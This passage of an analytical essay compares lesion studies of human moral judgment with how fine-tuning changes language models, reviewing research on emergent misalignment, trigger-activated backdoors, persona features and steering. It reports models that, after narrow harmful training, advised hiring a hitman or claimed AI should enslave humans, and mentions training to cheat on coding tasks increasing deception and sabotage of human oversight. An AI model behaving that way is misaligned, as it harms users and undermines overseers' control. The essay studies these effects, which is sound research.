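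Comparing the patient groups directly is also risky, because the healthy controls differed too. McCormick and colleagues contrast the 34% approval rate of their hippocampal patients in London with the 70.5% rate of the prefrontal patients in Iowa, but their own healthy controls approved 65%. The Iowa odds ratio implies a much lower rate for healthy people there. A rate of 70.5% corresponds to odds of about 2.4, and dividing by 4.7 gives odds of about 0.5, or a rate of roughly 34%. The hippocampal patients in London therefore approved about as often as healthy people in Iowa, and the prefrontal patients in Iowa approved only slightly more often than healthy people in London. It is sounder to compare each patient group with its own controls, and both groups did differ from theirs, but the figures don't provide a common standard of normal judgment for measuring the effects of the two lesions.

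McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) note in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* that several pathways link the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and that damage to either region probably disrupts those pathways. This also makes it hard to tell what each region does independently.

### Separate kinds of question, not separate moral domains

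The high-conflict dilemmas are mostly about killing one person to save others, and the stories about intention are all about causing harm, so none of these studies shows that someone can lose honesty, for example, while still caring about harm. Within judgments about harm, they show that brain damage can affect whether people accept a sacrifice for a greater good without affecting whether they accept a terrible act for selfish ends. It can also affect how people judge harmful intentions without affecting how they judge harmful outcomes.

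The impersonal scenarios do include some questions about honesty, such as whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet, but they also include diverting the boxcar, which kills one person to save five, just as pushing someone off the bridge does. Prefrontal patients' normal answers to the impersonal scenarios as a group therefore don't show that their honesty survived while their concern about harm did not. The difference between their answers to personal and impersonal scenarios probably has more to do with emotion. Healthy raters gave the actions in personal scenarios an average of 5.9 out of 7 for emotional impact, compared with 3.0 in impersonal ones.

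To show that judgments about honesty and harm depend on different brain regions, researchers would need one lesion that changed judgments about lying but not about injury, and another that did the opposite, with questions matched for emotional impact and difficulty. The brain may not be organised that way. Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012) reviewed the field in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* and found that every region linked to moral judgment had also been linked to other mental functions.

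### Broad changes in conduct

The patients' behaviour in daily life changes much more widely than their answers to dilemmas. Blumer and Benson (1975, cited in Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) described several people who became apathetic, irritable and brash after damage to the lower prefrontal cortex, and whose poor decisions often disrupted their work and personal lives. Standard tests found little or no intellectual deficit that could explain the change.

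The patients in the dilemma studies also had problems in everyday life. Koenigs and colleagues used interviews and reports from relatives to rate each patient's everyday empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and five of the six patients were severely impaired in all three. A patient can therefore give normal answers to 37 of 50 scenarios and still have severe emotional impairments. In the study of intentions, all nine patients had moderate or severe changes in personality, while none of the people with damage elsewhere in the brain did.

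Damage to the other two regions also has wider effects. Relatives said the hippocampal patients had become more easily overwhelmed and more dependent, though some of this may be a reaction to living with amnesia. In a trust game, people with basolateral amygdala damage send strangers about twice as much money as other people do. They do so even when the recipients fail to reciprocate, according to Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*. But *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) found that their generosity declines more steeply than usual as the recipient becomes less close to them. Neither result involves sacrificing lives, so the damage affects other kinds of decisions too.

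Prefrontal damage tends to impair moral behaviour more when it occurs in childhood than in adulthood. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two people who were injured before the age of ten and, in their early twenties, lacked empathy and behaved amorally. It also cites research in which earlier damage led to milder cognitive problems but more severe impairments in social and moral reasoning. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it.

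The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* describes research in which people injured early were also more willing to break moral rules for their own benefit. People injured as adults reject such actions as often as uninjured people do. The likely reason is that a child uses this region to learn to care about other people's welfare, whereas an adult has already learned it. An early injury would then do harm both by removing tissue and by changing everything the child later learns with what remains. These cases are therefore poor evidence of what removal alone does, but they show that a lesion in one region can broadly affect a person's moral life. Few cases have been published, and doctors may be more likely to report the most severe.

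Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia erodes personality and social conduct. People with the disease tend to lack empathy and to give more utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* links those answers to loss of tissue in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, even though the patients had lost more tissue at the front of the temporal lobes. The study therefore supports the lesion findings on dilemmas. The wider decline in conduct is weaker evidence about whether moral functions are separable, because the disease damages several regions at once.

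The premise that focal damage "can disturb one aspect of moral judgment and spare others" holds for adults answering questions about harm, though the groups were small and some patients took part in more than one study. The broader claim that human lesions act narrowly on morality is not supported, because the same prefrontal damage that changes answers to 13 dilemmas also weakens guilt and empathy in everyday life, and in a child it can prevent much of ordinary moral development. These broad effects do not show that human morality is a single thing, since one region may serve many functions that other lesions could separate.

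## What does fine-tuning change inside a network?

Fine-tuning doesn't remove anything from a model, but training on one task can change performance on another. We can see how this happens by looking at a single training step.

### One training step

Training needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired one. Let θ stand for all the weights and L_A(θ) for the loss on task A. The gradient, ∇L_A(θ), lists how quickly that loss would rise with a small increase in each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight the other way:

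θ′ = θ − η ∇L_A(θ).

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Task B does not appear in this rule, but its loss depends on the same weights. For a small step, the change in B's loss is roughly B's gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

L_B(θ′) − L_B(θ) ≈ ∇L_B · (θ′ − θ) = −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B.

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A weight contributes only if both losses depend on it. Training on A also improves B if the sum is positive and makes B worse if it is negative. If the sum is zero, B stays the same to a first approximation, either because the tasks use different weights or because the contributions cancel out.

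*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a related formula, due to Ren and Sutherland, for how training on one prompt changes a model's prediction on another. The effect depends partly on how similarly the two prompts' outputs respond to weight changes. It also depends on how far the model's current answer to the training prompt is from the target, so training on an example the model already answers as desired changes its predictions little on any prompt.

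Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. Still, *Model Merging* (2026) found that the gradient from the first pass through the data dominated the whole course of fine-tuning on several image-recognition tasks.

### A network that looks modular by one test and unified by the other

Suppose a network has a shared unit with weight s that feeds two outputs, yA = s·a and yB = s·b, and that s, a and b all equal 1. Setting a to 0 removes yA and spares yB, and setting b to 0 does the reverse, so together the two changes produce a double dissociation.

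We now train the network to bring yA to 0, using half the square of yA as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is 1 for s, 1 for a and 0 for b. One step therefore lowers s and a to 0.9 and leaves b at 1, so yA falls to 0.81 and yB to 0.90. No training example involved B, but yB fell because it also depends on s. Further training drives both outputs towards 0.

| Intervention | yA | yB |
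|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 | 1 |
| **Set a to 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **Set b to 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **Train on A, 1 step** | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| **Train on A, 100 steps** | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| **Train on A with s frozen, 100 steps** | 0.00 | 1 |

This network has a shared stage followed by two separate ones, so someone who saw only the ablations could reasonably call it modular, and someone who saw only the ordinary training could reasonably call it unified.

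If the network instead had a single weight, s, yA and yB would both equal s. No ablation could change one output without the other, and training on A would again change B. Since training on A changes B whether or not the network has separate later parts, observing that change is weak evidence of which kind of network we have. It would be more informative if training on A with every weight free to change left B unchanged, because the two tasks would then probably share little.

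Freezing s can confine the change, as can adding training examples with a target yB of 1. With those examples, training can meet both targets by bringing a to 0 while keeping s × b at 1. How far a change spreads therefore depends on the network, which weights can change, and what else is in the training data.

### How well overlap predicts spread

The first-order formula can fail when a task's loss starts at its minimum. Suppose B's task is to keep yB at 1. The gradient of its loss is initially zero, so the formula predicts no change. But the loss, half the squared error, rises to 0.005 after one step and to about 0.31 after a hundred.

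*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for safety training. If a model is already optimal at some skill, small changes to the weights harm that skill in proportion to the square of their size, and much more in some directions than in others. Fine-tuning may avoid the sensitive directions at first but curve into them later. Under the paper's conditions, the harm then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, early in training. The main proof assumes a perfectly optimised starting model, which no real model is, but it shows why checking only the first gradient could miss later damage.

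*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap in two language models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. It compared the gradients of the insecure coding examples, and of an equal number of similar but secure ones, with the gradients of the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. If one example of each kind is picked at random, the insecure one is closer to the harmful answers 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. Chance would give 50%, so the overlap in the Qwen model is weak. Both figures come from models that had already been trained on the insecure code, so they don't show how much overlap there was beforehand.

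Two other studies do examine the models as they were before the narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the closer a prompt's activations were to those of the training prompts, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated prompts in similar directions, particularly where the two sets of activations had overlapped before fine-tuning. The effects of fine-tuning therefore spread to other prompts to varying degrees, as we would expect from the formula.

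The overlap is harder to identify precisely. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of shared directions from the activations throughout training prevented the broad misalignment, but removing the same directions from the weight gradient made almost no difference.

### Adapters and restricted training

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter keeps a weight matrix W frozen and adds a small change to it, the product of two much thinner matrices: W′ = W + PQ. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the smallest adapter consists of one column and one row of 4,000 numbers each, so training sets 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Multiplying the column by the row still gives a full-sized matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*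 (2026) points out that an adapter produces an update at every position in W.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further, training only 13 numbers in a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights. The model's score on school-level maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. Each number controlled a fixed pattern of change in the existing weight matrices. The method worked best with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, the score reached only 83% with 13 numbers. The count of trained numbers is therefore a poor measure of how local a change is or how much behaviour it can affect.

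Adapters can also cause damage that isn't necessary for learning the new task. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters often add strong new directions to the weights, unlike any in the original model. Shrinking those directions hardly affected performance on the new task, but it substantially improved the model's predictions of text like its original training data.

The closest real counterpart to freezing s comes from a small language model with 67 million weights. Researchers had split its weight matrices into simple components and labelled each one according to the text that activated it. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Of 16 components that seemed relevant, most responded to foreign languages in general, and only one had a label that mentioned German alone. Training only the multiplier on that component, a single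 number, reduced the model's German predictions to the level of random guessing and did very little harm to its English. As few as four German tokens were enough. The model's French and Spanish were almost unaffected, although the training did nothing to protect them.

Low-rank adapters trained for the same purpose usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian badly. An adapter restricted to the one matrix that contained the German component did too, so choosing the right matrix was not enough to prevent the damage. The single-number edit also damaged Italian, probably because the component was not purely German, despite its label. The model is tiny and writes poorly, and finding the component had already required a lot of German text. Even so, with the same model and the same goal, one form of fine-tuning caused a much broader loss than another.

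A weight can be essential to a network and still be a poor choice for training. "Super weights" are a few individual weights whose removal can cripple a model. *Super Weights in LLMs* reports that training only these weights failed, whereas training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised a small model's score on a science test from 60.65% to 64.18%. By contrast, *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) found that in Qwen models trained on maths, changes to random subsets of weights had almost no effect on the predictions. The experiments differed in their models, tasks and ways of choosing the weights, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement about random weights.

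### Where real updates fall

Without such restrictions, supervised fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning did change were scattered through almost every layer and weight matrix.

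Some of that apparent sparseness comes from rounding. Models usually store weights with limited precision, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value disappears when the computer stores the weight. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a measure that allows for this and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparseness vanished. They still found that separate runs from the same starting model tended to change the same weights, even with different data, so the changes were not random.

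Fine-tuning can cause widespread changes that are larger in some layers than in others. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found the largest changes in the final layers of models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Yet those layers were not the best ones to train. Models with adapters only in the middle layers scored 37.5% on a set of maths problems, compared with 28% for models with adapters in every layer.

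Fine-tuning also changes some types of component more than others. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that training Llama models to follow instructions changed their feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, more than their attention heads. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) studied a large model that combines attention with Mamba, another kind of layer, and found that only 6% of an adapter's total change was in the attention parts.

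The training data can affect where in a network fine-tuning makes its changes. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to correct its descriptions of teaching. Between 75% and 93% of the change occurred in the last step, which turns the model's internal state into words. The model had mostly memorised phrases from its training data. Of its 750 descriptions, 748 contained exact copies of phrases from a bank of 100. When the training required more varied answers, more of the change occurred in the earlier computation.

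The location of the weight changes is also a poor predictor of how the model's activations and behaviour will change. In *Not How Many, But Which*, most of the selected weights were in lower layers, but the predictions changed most in later layers because the effects accumulated from layer to layer. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the main direction in which fine-tuning shifted the activations was more closely tied to features incidental to the task than to the skills the training was meant to teach. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples therefore does not necessarily limit how widely the model changes internally.

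### How fine-tuning differs from a lesion

The German experiment is about as close as fine-tuning gets to a lesion, because it removed one ability and spared most others. But training left the component in place, and in the more selective solution it made the multiplier negative, so the component pushed the model's predictions the opposite way. Fine-tuning can redirect existing components as well as add behaviour. A lesion adds nothing, though it can release behaviour that the lost tissue used to restrain.

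Fine-tuning also changes weights to meet a training objective, so which weights change in a given model depends on the target answers and on any examples of behaviour to preserve. Broad effects may therefore occur because the objective did not penalise changes to the model's other behaviour.

Fine-tuning often leaves a network's original mechanisms intact. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so deleting it restores the original model exactly. Full fine-tuning overwrites the weights but may still preserve much of what they did. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training could make models misaligned, aligned and misaligned again in repeated cycles. People sometimes recover abilities after a stroke, but the dead tissue doesn't return, and nobody can switch the injury on and off to compare the same brain with and without it.

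### Learning, conditioning or indoctrination?

Fine-tuning is more like human learning than like brain damage, because learning also changes existing connections. But "learning" can mean following an instruction for an afternoon or acquiring a habit through practice. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) draws a similar distinction between information a model holds in its context, the text it is currently processing, and information it holds in its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is more like acquiring a habit, whereas an instruction in a prompt is like being told something.

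Fine-tuning partly resembles conditioning. Reinforcement learning is similar to training an animal with rewards. The graded spread that Li and colleagues found also resembles a familiar result from animal learning, in which a dog trained to respond to one tone responds more weakly to other tones the more they differ from it. Supervised fine-tuning is less like conditioning because it gives the model the full answer to imitate, and the model can then answer questions that did not appear in its training.

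Fine-tuning on insecure code resembles indoctrination in that the training is one-sided. The model gets only one kind of example, with no arguments against it, and cannot opt out. However, indoctrination usually teaches a doctrine, and the insecure-code examples didn't state one. The closest match is probably drilled imitation, in which a person copies the same kind of bad work thousands of times, with no explanation and almost no other experience in between.

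That last condition is hard to meet in a human life. Someone who practised one kind of wrongdoing every day would still spend time with family, colleagues and strangers who expected decent behaviour, and those interactions would act like the extra examples that keep yB at 1. A model in narrow fine-tuning usually gets no such examples, so its behaviour might change more broadly than the person's even if its values were just as separable.

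## Why does narrow harmful fine-tuning spread, and does the spread show a single moral factor?

Overlapping gradients explain how training on one task can change behavior on another, but not why a model trained to write faulty code should start advising murder when asked about marriage. Something the model learned earlier must connect the two, and the possible connections have very different implications for whether its moral conduct has separable parts.

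### What the insecure-code experiment found

In each of Betley and colleagues' training examples, a user makes an ordinary request for help with code, and the reply is only code with a security hole, without comments or explanation. Models trained on these examples sometimes suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, or declared that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

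The effect is clearest on those eight questions. Betley and colleagues also used 48 preregistered questions. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, a referee points out that misalignment was much lower on these, at around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and argued that the exact rate matters less than the existence of the effect. But the rate does matter for modularity, because "broad" describes the range of topics on which the model sometimes misbehaves, and on most of them it usually still behaves well.

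The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The faulty code alone is therefore not the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the model perceives behind the assistant's replies. The referee preferred a plainer reading, in which the request for insecure code is a strong harmless cue and the model ties the bad code to that cue. On either reading, the model learns something about the situation as well as the code.

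Another experiment produced models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a particular word, appeared in the user's message. Without it, the same weights produced normal behavior, so the training had not destroyed whatever the models need to behave well.

Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, leaving that instruction out of the training data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. This training also caused misalignment, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. Similarly, models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to format their answers as Python code.

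### The case for a single factor

The simplest explanation for the spread is that the model has one internal variable, m, that controls how badly it behaves. Training on insecure code raises m because a higher m makes insecure code more likely, and every other behavior that depends on m gets worse too.

The variety of harmful training sets supports this. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes models each trained on wrong answers in one of several fields. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Good conduct spreads too. Training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to bring the model trained on insecure code back to 0% misaligned answers. This rapid recovery may be partly an artefact, since *An Emergent Mirage* reports a similar result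 that was largely due to differences in response length.

The most direct evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind OpenAI's account. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many "features", each a direction that tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. Adding its direction to the original model's activations (called steering) produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent. Subtracting it almost eliminated them in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information, so something else must have contributed there.

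The single-factor theory can be tested by fine-tuning the same model on two different training sets. Suppose fine-tuning changes nothing relevant except m, and each bad behaviour i becomes more common as m rises, according to some function f_i(m). The functions may differ, so one behaviour can change much more than another. But the training set that raises m further must make every bad behaviour at least as common as the other does. The theory therefore rules out a crossover, in which one training set increases lying more and the other increases cruelty more. Shallice reasoned the same way about patients with different amounts of a single resource.

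### A change of persona

In a longer 2025 version of *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues call their feature the "toxic persona" and explain that it seems to represent a simulated character with consistent traits, not any one trait. They do not describe it as a moral factor. According to OpenAI, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal or a villain in a story.

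A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, and it can predict what comes next more easily if it represents what kind of person is speaking. Someone who hides a security hole in a stranger's program is probably malicious. Training on thousands of such replies makes the model more likely to respond as a malicious person would, which includes giving bad advice on unrelated subjects such as marriage. This explains why the harm doesn't spread in the control where the user asks for insecure code, since a helpful teacher would also supply it.

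In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four openly available models. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origin of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

A persona could change many behaviours together even if each could also change separately. An actor playing a villain may lie and threaten because the part calls for both, then play a kind character who lies but doesn't threaten. If a model can do the same, its lying and threatening occur together because of the role, not because they share a mechanism.

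The toxic persona is one of the five features that steer GPT-4o most strongly towards misalignment, according to Betley and colleagues' reply to the referees. The other four concern sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction and descriptions of "what not to do". Sarcasm is not a moral failing, so the list looks more like evidence of a change in persona than of a change in a moral variable.

However, a simple change of role does not fit all the evidence. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral foundations questionnaire as 100 different characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide. If fine-tuning only replaced the helpful assistant with a villain, the model should still play these characters as well as before, but its answers became cruder. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after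 training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. When given no role, most of the models trained on insecure code rated all the moral foundations highly, unlike the original models playing toxic characters, which rated care and fairness low.

Costa and Vicente conclude that the model's ability to keep characters apart deteriorates, perhaps alongside a shift towards a darker character. This "persona-model collapse" would make fine-tuning somewhat more like brain damage, since losing one general ability would disturb many kinds of behaviour. But much of the change also occurred after harmless training. Repeated answers to the same question became 75% less consistent on average after training on insecure code, and 60% less consistent after training on secure code.

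### A general evaluation of conduct

Perhaps the model represents how good or bad a reply is by any standard, moral or not, and harmful fine-tuning trains it to produce bad ones. This would explain why training a model on wrong advice about car maintenance, which need not be immoral, leads it to suggest crimes.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues partly fits this idea. They trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as a general sense of quality would predict, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Good answers are unlikely to teach a model to be bad, so the model may instead have forgotten some of its earlier safety training, as can happen in any further training. Forgetting may also cause some of the spread after harmful fine-tuning.

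The evaluation would have to cover conduct, not just text, because training on insecure code is harmless when the user has asked for it. Even so, different considerations could lead to the same verdict. A person can judge a lie and a theft equally wrong for different reasons, and might lose the ability to recognise one but not the other. In a network, separate detectors for dishonesty and cruelty could contribute to a single verdict. Fine-tuning might reverse how the model uses that verdict but leave both detectors intact. Ablating one detector could then still have a selective effect.

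Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether training a model in good conduct simply makes it "good". They started with a small Mistral model that gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests, and trained copies of it to handle one kind of harmful request, either for help with harassment or with illegal acts. Another model had revised the training answers to follow one of four written constitutions, based on consequentialism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics or subordination to humans. The trained models became safer well beyond the topic they were trained on. Even in the least successful one, the rate of unsafe responses was about 56 percentage points lower than in the original.

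The models became good in different ways. Del Pinal and colleagues asked them whether they would endorse various ethical statements. Consequentialist training increased agreement with utilitarian statements and reduced agreement with statements about duty, while Kantian training did the opposite. A single scale from bad to good can't produce these opposite shifts. The other two constitutions gave less clear results, partly because the original model already agreed with virtue ethics. The training answers may have contained each theory's vocabulary, so the models may have learned characteristic phrases as much as distinct values.

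### Ordinary generalisation to similar prompts

Li and colleagues think a model trained to answer some prompts harmfully will also answer others harmfully to the extent that it represents the two sets of prompts similarly, so the spread needs no special explanation.

To test this, they took 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They recorded the original model's activations for each prompt and measured their distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from the average activations for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model, and another model scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and training set. The same distances hardly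 predicted how harmful the original models' answers were, with an average correlation of −0.07.

The trend is convincing, but the figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, and used the layer with the strongest correlation in each model.

They also changed the format of the training data but kept the content. For example, they turned a piece of bad medical advice into a coding task whose solution contained the same advice. The change of format reduced the rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions by 52.5% on average. If the training acted on a moral variable, the harmful content should matter much more than its format.

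The third test compared misalignment directions, each of which is the average difference between a model's activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Earlier work had found very similar directions in models trained on different harmful datasets, which suggested a common mechanism. Li and colleagues compared directions from a wider range of datasets. A similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

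| Model | Training sets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Olmo** | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| **Olmo** | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| **Olmo** | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| **Qwen** | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| **Qwen** | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| **Qwen** | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

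The "unpopular tastes" are harmless, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The direction for bad medical advice was more similar to the direction for these tastes than to the one for the same medical advice in code, so these directions evidently depend heavily on format. Li and colleagues also found that ablating a direction taken from one fine-tuned model does not reliably help another.

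### What a defender of the single factor can reply

A defender of the single-factor view can reply that prompts engage a single factor more strongly the more they resemble the training data. The trigger experiment shows that a prompt can switch misalignment on and off, and the format result also fits if training on code engages the factor mainly on prompts that look like code. But the unified moral factor was supposed to govern conduct across moral domains, and a factor that has little influence far from the training data does not do that.

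A defender of a single moral factor can reply that each direction mixes the common factor with irrelevant differences in style and subject. Suppose two directions of equal length each consist of a shared part and a part of their own, with all three parts at right angles to one another. Their similarity is then the shared part's fraction of the squared length. A similarity of 0.77 would mean that the shared part makes up 77% of the squared length, and a similarity near zero would mean that there is almost no shared part. To explain a similarity near zero, the defender must say either that the other parts happen to cancel the shared one or that a very small shared part has a large effect on behaviour. Both are possible, but neither is the natural reading.

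Li and colleagues' objection to the persona explanation is weaker. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with original models instructed to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the instruction. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil persona. But the −0.08 averages very different results, from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. The harmfulness of a model instructed to be evil can also depend strongly on the prompt, so an uneven spread does not rule out a persona.

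Distance also failed to predict some large effects. Adding a random token or two to the end of a question could change the harmfulness of the answer by more than 50 points. Li and colleagues could predict these changes moderately well only with a direction they had fitted to the fine-tuned models' harmfulness scores.

Similarity between prompts better explains which answers fine-tuning changes than how it changes them. Nothing in a file of insecure code resembles the claim that AI should enslave humans. To explain why a model trained on such code makes that claim, rather than just giving careless answers, we probably still need something like a persona or a general evaluation. Ordinary generalisation could then determine which prompts bring out that persona or evaluation.

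### Attention heads shared by three models

If different harmful datasets changed the same components, that would support a common mechanism. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components in three copies of a small Qwen model, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports.

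They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model, and measured how far each copy moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction. They ranked 368 heads in each of three models, and the same three heads were in the top five every time. Two random lists of five would share fewer than 0.1 heads on average.

They then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

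| Training set | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical** | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| **Financial** | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| **Sports** | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. Haseeb and Tahir also transferred the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, the transferred outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect that the model's own outputs had on its preference for misaligned answers. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable between models.

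This is good evidence that three harmful datasets act through some of the same components. But all three consist of bad advice in the same format, and Li and colleagues found similar directions for bad-advice datasets in particular. Insecure code would have been a harder test. The final comparison also used only nine questions and one training run per dataset.

Even if the same heads mattered for insecure code, they would not have to be a moral factor. One head may carry information that many separate functions need, so a change to it can change several behaviours together, as with the weight s in the toy network. Misaligned answers also remained after the replacement, particularly in the medical model, so these heads are not their only cause.

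### How uneven the spread is

Most studies report one overall rate of misalignment, which can't show a crossover. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery of the user's opinions and help with weapons of mass destruction. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data.

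The rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions correlated strongly with the average change across the behaviours (rank correlation 0.84). Either a common factor or a shared persona could explain this. But the rate left 40.5% of the variation in the models' profiles unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

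Many of those pairs involve different original models, which might respond differently to the same factor, so comparing datasets by their average effect on the same eight models is fairer. Training on incorrect financial advice produced misaligned answers to 18% of Betley and colleagues' questions, compared with 8% for training on hallucinations (made-up facts). Yet the hallucination data caused more than twice as much change across the eight behaviours. Insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions in these models but increased discrimination by 0.18. These results look like the crossover that a single factor can't produce. They are not conclusive, because each combination had only one training run and some wrong answers may reflect lost knowledge instead of worse conduct.

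In one model, Qwen3.8-27B, none of the training changed any behaviour much. Domingues and colleagues suggest this is because the low-rank adapter could not change most of the layers that move information between tokens. If so, how widely harmful behaviour spreads depends partly on which weights the training can change.

Other studies also found uneven effects. Zhang and colleagues report that a fine-tuned model's average harmlessness score could range from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. Some questions were more vulnerable than others before any harmful training, but the pattern also varied with the training data. In their reply to the referees, Betley and colleagues mention another finding by Wang and colleagues, that training a model to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of human oversight without causing broad misalignment.

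Models' descriptions of themselves also vary with the kind of training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models rated themselves on several moral foundations. The average rating was −0.17 for the original models, 0.09 for models misaligned by training on trivia, and −0.29 for those misaligned by training on code, so the two kinds of training moved the ratings in opposite directions. This is weaker evidence than the measurements of behaviour, because a model's description of itself may not match its conduct.

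### What broad spread implies about separable parts

When training on code changes a model's answers about marriage, money and politics, those answers probably depend on something in common that the training changes. It could be a persona, an evaluation, a few attention heads or just overlapping representations of the prompts. This spread would be unlikely if the model's moral functions shared nothing, so it is evidence against that extreme form of modularity.

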